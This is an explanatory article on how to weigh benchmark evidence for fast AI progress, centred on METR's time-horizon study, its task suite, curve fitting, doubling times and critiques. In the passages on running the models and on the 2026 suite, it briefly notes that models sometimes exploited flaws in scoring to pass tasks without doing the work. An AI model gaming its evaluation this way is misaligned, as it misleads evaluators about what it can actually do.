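# How to judge benchmark evidence for rapid progress in language models

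## The argument from benchmark results to rapid progress

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, such as answers, essays and computer code. The companies that build these models release new versions every few months and publish each version's scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. New models usually score higher than old ones, and many people take this as proof that the technology is improving fast and will soon do much more than it does now.

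Benchmarks were first used to find out whether anyone was making progress on a concrete task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA, the research agency of the US military, adopted the method in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had promised language translation and object recognition within months or a few years and had come nowhere near. DARPA had data for each problem made public and scored the competing systems on further data that their builders had not seen. Conclusions about AI in general need assumptions as well as a score, and broader conclusions need more of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the need for assumptions as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that a measurement M of some models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A.

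### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a university group writes 100 questions in law, medicine and engineering and gives one point for each right answer. The best model in January 2024 scores 40, the best in January 2025 scores 60, and the best in January 2026 scores 80. Each is a frontier model when it is released, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time. By 2026, the model that scored 40 is no longer a frontier model.

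Scores on such a test cannot climb by 20 points a year for long, because they cannot exceed 100 and usually stop lower, since some answer keys contain mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot be much above 93%. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, where the differences could be due to chance, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that top models score so high that their results no longer show which is better.

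*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are within statistical error of one another and near the highest score the test allows. If five models cluster at 30%, the benchmark has stagnated but isn't saturated, and a new kind of model may still score higher. The paper rates 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as highly saturated, but its index measures only how close the top scores are to one another, so some of the 29 may have only stagnated.

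Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, or that the questions are too few or too easy to show differences that still exist. In either case, the flat scores that follow don't show that progress has stopped.

### Level, rate and acceleration

People cite results like 40, 60 and 80 to support three different kinds of claim: about the level (how capable models are now), the rate (how fast that capability is growing) and acceleration (whether that growth is speeding up). In the invented test, the level is 80, the rate is 20 points a year, and there is no acceleration because the score rose by the same amount in both years.

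Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If the graders gave every model 10 points it had not earned, the true scores are 30, 50 and 70, so the reported level was wrong but the rate was right. Suppose instead that the testers let the 2026 model use a calculator and make several attempts, while the 2024 model got one attempt and no tools. With the same help, the older model would have scored 55. The 2026 score of 80 is still correct for a model with that help, but the average gain falls from 20 points a year to 12.5.

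Evidence of acceleration is even less robust, because it depends on both the release dates and the choice of scale, and the scale matters as much as the dates. If the last model had come out in July 2025 instead of January 2026, the second gain of 20 points would have taken half as long as the first, and the same three scores would show the rate doubling. The scores also show acceleration if we count errors, which fell from 60 to 40 to 20, a drop of a third in the first year and a half in the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) converts scores into capability with an S-shaped curve, score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function. With α set to 1, capability rises by 0.81 between scores of 40 and 60 and by 0.98 between 60 and 80, so progress that was steady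 in points sped up by about a fifth in capability.

Chance also affects each successive claim more than the last. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a large pool, with a fresh sample for each model, the usual 95% margin is about 8 points either way for the score of 80, about 12 points for the gain from 60 to 80, and about 23 points for the difference between the two yearly gains. (Some of this error cancels if all the models answer the same questions.) So the test gives a fair idea of the level and clearly shows that the models improved, but it could not distinguish steady progress from a rate that had doubled.

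Acceleration is also hard to establish from real data. Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks and found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They also warn against inferring acceleration from benchmarks that saturate in quick succession, because the tests may have been about equally hard, in which case a steadily improving model would pass them all at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, all three weighted towards mathematics and programming. Models also improved on the fourth, which allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools,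 but a straight line fitted those results best.

### Rising scores and weaker tests

Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports both large gains and declining trust in the tests that show them. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to be hard for AI. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. According to the report's summary, tests that should have stayed hard for years saturate "in months". The main text instead gives harder tests a useful life of a few years, which fits MMLU better. Humanity's Last Exam was still far from saturated when Lee wrote in April 2026, more than a year after its release, with a best score of 44.7%.

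The survey also treats a high rate of improvement as evidence of acceleration. It describes the pace of improvement in software engineering and computer use as "rapidly accelerating" and cites SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, where the best model went from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. (A human baseline is the recorded time or score of people attempting the same tasks as the models.) Those two values show a very high rate of improvement, but showing that the rate increased would require a third value.

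Among reliability problems, Stanford HAI lists developers' results that outside testers could not match, companies that may have tuned models to a particular leaderboard, and contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It still assumes, for its own charts, that the scores companies report are accurate. It also mistakenly reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, are invalid. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and then had reviewers check them. In GSM8K, 42 of those 50 were invalid, and the Stanford HAI survey printed that count as a percentage. For the benchmark as a whole, Truong and colleagues cite a figure of about 5%, which covers ambiguous questions and wrong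 answer keys. That figure excludes faults in the automatic grading, which can be much more common.

### The argument in six steps

Specialists in educational testing have long divided the reasoning from a test score to a decision into separate inferences. The guide *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists the four that the measurement theorist Michael Kane distinguished: from performance to score, from score to performance on the test's whole domain, from there to performance in the real world, and from real-world performance to a decision. The argument about AI progress needs a few more because it covers several models over several years. It concludes, roughly, that language models are improving fast and will soon do much of what skilled people do at work. Drawing that conclusion from scores of 40, 60 and 80 requires accepting six things.

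1. The result is precise. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have produced similar scores, and the margin of error is small compared with the gains.

2. The result reflects ability, and neither leaked answers nor the test set-up produced it. Part of the set-up is elicitation: the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Another part is grading, which can hide ability as well as inflate it. One automatic grader for GSM8K marked "$7.00" wrong where the key had "$7". On the same benchmark, as Truong and colleagues report, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision of the questions and second from the top afterwards.

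3. Equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. The questions that separate a score of 80 from a score of 60 are probably harder than those that separate 60 from 40, and the scores alone do not reveal by how much.

4. The trend is real and will continue. A straight line through the invented scores predicts 100 for January 2027. If the latest gain repeats on the S-shaped curve, the prediction is 91. Neither forecast takes account of what drives the gains, and Ho and colleagues name possible changes in both directions: slower growth in computing power for training, or AI systems that speed up AI research.

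5. The ability extends to other kinds of tasks. Benchmarks favour verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically and quickly, and such tasks are also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why the speed-up it found in mathematics and programming may not be general.

6. The ability shows in actual work. Here a product built around the model, the people who check its output and the cost of its mistakes all come into play. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented content because of the way they had built them. A later evaluation, which Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites, found such content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

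Few claims need all six steps. A precise score and a clean test are enough to show that the best model of 2026 can answer most questions of this type. The claim that the best model improved as much in 2025 as in 2024 also requires trust in the scale. A forecast that models will take over much of a law firm's work by 2028 depends on all six steps. A reader who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only a 53% chance.

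Reynolds adds that the steps of an argument may not connect, a problem that checking them one at a time would miss. Kane's observation that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link assumes that the links connect. Suppose one study finds that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another finds that a firm's lawyers produce good memos with an AI research tool and a round of human review. Both concern "legal work" and both may be sound, but the second study's conclusion doesn't depend on the first study's score, because it tested a different system on different tasks. The firm's study could support a conclusion about that firm even if the benchmark had never existed. Such direct evidence can replace the later steps of the argument, but only for the setting it came from.

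### How much a result should change a view

Because every benchmark has faults, a reader learns more by asking how much a study should change their view, and of which claim, than by asking whether it is flawed. The size of that change depends on the likelihood ratio, P(E | H1) / P(E | H2), which is how many times more probable the evidence E is if hypothesis H1 is true than if its rival H2 is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, evidence supports H1 over H2 exactly when the ratio is above 1, and the size of the ratio measures how strong the support is. Multiplying the prior odds of H1 against H2 by the ratio gives the updated odds.

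The scores in this example are again invented, as are the probabilities. A rise from 40 to 80 might have a probability of 60% if models became much better at questions of this kind between 2024 and 2026, and 6% if they hardly improved, because it would then take a large leak of answers to produce it. The rise is 10 times as likely if models became much better, so a reader who began at even odds should now be about 91% confident that they did. The same rise is much weaker evidence that models will do most of a law firm's work by 2028. It is quite likely whether or not they will, with probabilities of perhaps 60% if they will and 40% if they won't. It is only 1.5 times as likely if they will, so the same reader should move from 50% to 60%.

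Now suppose someone discovers that a fifth of the questions were on the internet before the 2026 model's training ended. The rise becomes easier to explain without real improvement, so the probability of the rise under H2 goes up to perhaps 20%. The ratio drops from 10 to 3, which still leaves the reader 75% confident, so the study remains evidence despite its flaw. The forecast about law firms hardly changes, because there was little evidence for it to begin with.

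Much of the public argument over AI progress has focused on one study of this sort, METR's measurement of the length of tasks that models can complete. One of its main authors has complained, in a note from METR (2026), that many readers overstate its precision and conclude too much from it. In an exchange about the study's graph on Transformer's site, one writer objected to the verdict that the graph "cannot be saved" and proposed asking instead how one should and should not update on it. Another participant granted that it was decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, "but we already knew that", and thought it too noisy to show how much or how fast. Prior knowledge limits what such a result can add. If someone is already 99% sure that models are improving, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the figure only to 99.9%, but the same person may have started with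 no firm view about the rate of improvement.

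## How METR's time-horizon study measures AI models

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how capable AI models are and whether their abilities could be dangerous. Its time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), first appeared in March 2025. Ordinary benchmarks saturate too soon to be useful for comparing models released many years apart, so the study measured the length of the tasks models can complete, in human working time. METR timed skilled people on tasks that take from a second to more than a day, had models attempt the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

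METR's study estimates a 50% time horizon for each model. A model with a horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) consider this link between ability and an outside scale, the time people take, the key idea of the study. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, has no link to an outside scale. This lets it combine many benchmarks, but makes its scores harder to interpret than hours and minutes.

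### The tasks

The original study used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 belong to the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) suite, which METR wrote for the study because it needed tasks easy enough for models from before 2023. Each is a single step that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one task, people take about three seconds to pick the shell script from four file names: "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md".

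Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, given only examples of the result. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. The last seven tasks, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems in machine learning, and the study counts each as eight hours long.

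All 170 tasks are verifiable, and their instructions contain everything a newcomer needs. Almost all of them are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Tasks shorter than one minute mostly test whether a model knows what a software engineer knows. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could be paid projects on their own take around one hour.

### Timing the people

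To find out how long the tasks take people, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in the three fields. They had about five years of experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the models and had to work as fast as they could, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its current estimates.

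Only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the very short SWAA tasks. METR discarded the failed attempts and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one engineer finishes a task in one hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long, rather than the 2.5 hours an ordinary average would give. For 21 HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length themselves. Critics dispute some of these choices, but in a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though it affected the horizons of individual models much more.

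### Running the models

Since a language model only produces text, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line, carries out its commands and returns the results. Researchers test scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks and fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model and scaffold together, which they call an agent, on the real tasks.

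The study covered 12 frontier models and four slightly weaker ones, released between 2019 and 2025. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR now runs six attempts per task. Some tasks have a simple right answer, while others produce a score that METR converts to success or failure using a threshold. In HCAST, the threshold is the target that human testers also had to reach, and in RE-Bench it is the average score that people achieved in seven to nine hours. METR also looks for runs where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring without doing the work, and its reviewers decide whether to change the result.

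Some tasks are near-copies of one another, and a model that can do one can usually do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

Measuring models' ability in human time makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and they generally were. The logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates. Tasks that took people equally long could still differ a lot in difficulty for models, and success rates dropped abruptly between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones.

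### From successes and failures to a horizon

METR then fits a curve to each model's results that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation the curve is

logit(p) = α − β·log₂(t)

where t is the human time for the task, p is the model's probability of success, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With t in minutes, α is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, since log₂(1) = 0. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by β. A standard method called logistic regression finds the values of α and β that best fit the weighted results.

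At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. This gives α = β·log₂(t), or t = 2^(α/β). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of the horizon h, as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the logistic function.

Suppose a model has α = 4 and β = 0.5. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4/0.5) = 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. Each time task length doubles, the model's odds of success fall by about 39%.

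| Human time for the task | Log-odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | −1 | 27% |
| 4,096 minutes (about 68 hours) | −2 | 12% |

This method resembles item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from successes and failures. But METR uses the time humans need for a task as its difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from the models' results. It then estimates only how each model's success depends on that time.

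### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

For a user who needs a model to succeed four times out of five, the relevant figure is the 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln(4) is about 1.39. For the model in the example, log₂(t) = (4 − 1.39) / 0.5 = 5.23, so t is about 37 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of more than four hours.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(1.39/β), so it depends only on β, which measures how steeply success falls with task length. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. The example model has a ratio of nearly seven, so its success rate falls a little less steeply with task length than those of the real models.

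The 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate in the study, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. This agreement supports the trend less than it seems to, because if the slope β were the same for every model, the two doubling times would be identical however well the models performed. METR's note on the study's limitations points out that a two-parameter curve cannot fit short and long tasks separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter.

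Some work is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the example curve, the model reaches 98% only on tasks of about 70 seconds or less, but that figure is unreliable because METR's suite is too small to measure such high success rates. According to the same note, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

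The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, so the model may reliably complete some tasks of about that length and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model fails a particular two-hour task, running it again may therefore not help.

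### A doubling every seven months

METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds. The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes, and a later version added OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. On the later version's fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

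As a rough check, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds at the start of the series to 110 minutes at the end, a little over six years later. That is a factor of 3,300, or between 11 and 12 doublings, at about 6.3 months each. The exponential growth isn't a product of the curve fitting, because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates.

The study was designed to measure how fast time horizons grow more than the level of any one model. In a note, its main author names the slope of the trend and a forecast based on it as the study's two most important numbers, and adds that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. By a rough calculation, the average doubling time would be 5.4 months with the shorter horizon and 6.7 months with the longer one.

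Progress already showed signs of accelerating. The time horizon of o3 was clearly above the long-run trend line, and the horizon doubled every 143 days among 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models. Their main forecast, based on the longer record, was that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the trend continued and also held for real software work.

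To see what had improved, the researchers read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 cases, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more of the tasks and so failed on harder ones, but it suggests that the later model was better at responding to its own mistakes.

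### More tasks and a faster trend

By the end of 2025, models were succeeding at most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite, released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It revised another 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could get around the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. It also switched to different software for running the tests, which had only a small effect on the results.

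METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new suite and compared the trends. The longest trend still relied on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because METR had not retested those models.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

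The long-run figure of 196 days is slightly lower than the paper's 207 because it includes models from later in 2025. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth, so the estimated growth rate rose by about a quarter.

On the new tasks, the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although neither model had changed. The gap between them grew from a factor of 26 to a factor of 61. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and that the suite is better overall, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. A doubling time therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and part of any change between versions of the suite may come from the tasks.

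### The 16-hour limit

The larger suite also soon became too easy to measure the best models precisely. In January 2026 the highest estimate was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That month Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By early March METR, where she now works, had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

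On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its web page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The suite was close to saturation, and METR can't locate a model's 50% horizon without enough tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is eight hours. Its 50% horizon would be 32 hours if it were four times as long, and 48 hours if it were six times as long. Only results on tasks of such lengths could show which is right, and the suite had hardly any. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less and that METR needed to build much longer ones.

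### The update of November 2026

METR published the next version on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the new suite contains tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, where models did less well. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

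A 40-hour working week is about 22 times the horizon that the 2025 paper gave o3, though the tasks differ. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months.

It is less clear whether progress has sped up again. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, roughly half the long-run figure. But it is only somewhat shorter than the 131 days METR had already found for models since 2023, and it is longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The original doubling time was seven months, although Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, so a reader who takes it for the original rate will miss most of the difference between the early and recent trends.

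### Hours of human work, not hours of running time

The hours in a model's time horizon describe how long a task takes a person, not how long the model takes. Many people assume that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours, a misreading that METR lists first among its answers to common questions. On tasks that they complete, models are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up, so a model might finish a five-hour task in an hour. If a model ran for 30 hours on a problem that an engineer would solve in one, the run would count only as a success or failure on a one-hour task. A company's report that its model worked for 30 hours without interruption therefore doesn't indicate the model's time horizon.

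METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair uncovers a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

The task times also depend on who does the work. METR's testers were new to the project, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few real coding jobs from METR's work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a five-hour job for a contractor would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

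The title of Faisal's article avoids the mistake about running time by referring to a week's worth of human work, but it leaves out the success rate. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take humans about 7 to 10 hours.

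## How precise the measurements are

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. Its first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the study's lead author, wrote in METR's note on the measure's limitations that the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR can estimate the rate of growth much more precisely than any single horizon, but critics argue that neither estimate allows for errors in measuring how long people take to do the tasks.

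### How METR calculates the intervals

The tasks in METR's suite are a small sample of the software tasks it could have used, and different tasks would have given different horizons. To estimate how much the results depend on the sample, METR uses the bootstrap, which builds thousands of alternative suites out of the existing one. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the real suite. It then draws tasks from each of those families in the same way, and finally draws runs from each task. The larger suite has 79 families, and a typical alternative to it lacks more than a third of them and contains some of the others two or three times.

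Kwa and colleagues built 10,000 alternative suites and recalculated the results for each one. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of those results. For Opus 4.5, the horizon was below 1 hour 49 minutes in about one suite in 40, usually one with many hard tasks.

### Too few hard tasks

The intervals are wide when only a few tasks are close to the limit of what a model can do. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. If a model passes half of 14 unrelated tasks, the usual 95% interval for its true success rate is about 24% to 76%. On a success curve with a slope β of 0.6, typical of the models in the study, that range corresponds to nearly a factor of 4 in task length in each direction. METR's intervals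 were mostly narrower, about a factor of 2 each way, because the fitted curve also uses the results on shorter and longer tasks.

The larger suite of January 2026 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but the interval for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, was wider again. The table gives METR's estimates on that suite, with the Opus 4.6 figures as Cotra reports them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
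|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The lower limits are roughly half the estimates, but the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so that limit depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. If an alternative suite happens to leave out most of the tasks the model failed, the curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% success only at lengths METR never tested.

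*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of this interval and so hiding how far ahead Opus 4.6 might be. It also breaks down the model's results by task length. Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information about its limit.

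Those short tasks still affect METR's estimate, and can push it in the wrong direction. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and move its 50% point to a longer task length. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, but generally left them inside the published intervals.

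The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than the choice of curve does. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and says the result illustrates how much a few tasks can matter.

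### Why the rate is more precise than the level

Much of this error cancels when METR compares models, because they all attempt the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy for models, METR will overestimate every model's horizon. Suppose an earlier model's true horizon is one hour, a later model's is four hours, and the easy tasks double both measurements. METR would report two hours and eight hours, and the later model would still be two doublings ahead.

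The long range of the data also makes the estimate of the doubling time more precise. The horizon doubled more than 11 times between GPT-2 and o3, so an error of a factor of 2 in one endpoint would change the average doubling time by less than a tenth. For both reasons, the interval for the long-run doubling time is only about 19% either way, even though a single model's horizon could be half or twice the estimate.

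Trends over shorter periods are based on less data. On the larger suite, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. It estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but gives no interval.

It is less clear how much the cancellation helps in comparing two particular models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude was obviously more capable. LawrenceC, a METR employee, replied that differences between models are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks they share. A difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. Kwa is more cautious and describes the error in such comparisons as only "a bit smaller". He sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

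### Witkin's objections to the human times

The bootstrap treats the length of each task as exactly known. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times behind those lengths are so poor that the study supports no meaningful conclusion. (He also objects to leaked answers and unrealistic tasks, which would be problems even if the times were perfect.)

Witkin's first complaint is that METR had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. Some tasks had no usable times, only a researcher's estimate, so the average for the rest was slightly higher. Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from having so few attempts, and he expects it to be enormous.

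METR has since found that about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. By the same calculation, the average of three attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.8. These errors are large for a single task, but a time horizon depends on many tasks, and independent errors partly cancel. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the observed spread, their results changed little.

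Collecting more attempts would not remove a bias shared by all of METR's timings. The HCAST team recruited its 140 engineers mainly through METR employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks. These engineers may be faster or slower than software engineers in general, and readers cannot tell which from the timings alone.

Witkin also thinks the pay made people work more slowly. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for success and another for being the fastest on a task. Most could not count on the speed bonus, so they earned more from a task by taking longer. But an engineer with other tasks waiting could earn the same hourly rate by finishing and starting the next one. Kwa and colleagues describe an opposite incentive, in which contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or by leaving a hard task for one where they were likelier to succeed.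 METR then discarded the failed attempts and kept only the times of successful ones, which made hard tasks look shorter than they are.

The most concrete evidence that the times are too long is METR's own comparison, in which the people who maintained its code were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. The comparison covers only four jobs. Three took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 69 to 93 minutes. One of these was to write simple comments in ten files, which is quick for someone who already knows what the files do. The fourth job took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

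Familiarity with the code probably explains most of these gaps. METR designed the tasks in its suite to need little background, so experts should have less of an advantage on them, though four jobs are too few to tell how much less. Witkin points out that the gap still matters for questions about replacing staff, because a model that can do five hours of a contractor's work may replace only one hour of a specialist's.

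### When a constant error leaves the rate unchanged

Defenders of the study often reply that any errors in the human times all run the same way, so they may change the level of the graph but not the rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Models would reach a one-month horizon about 0.6 years later than forecast if all horizons were really half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

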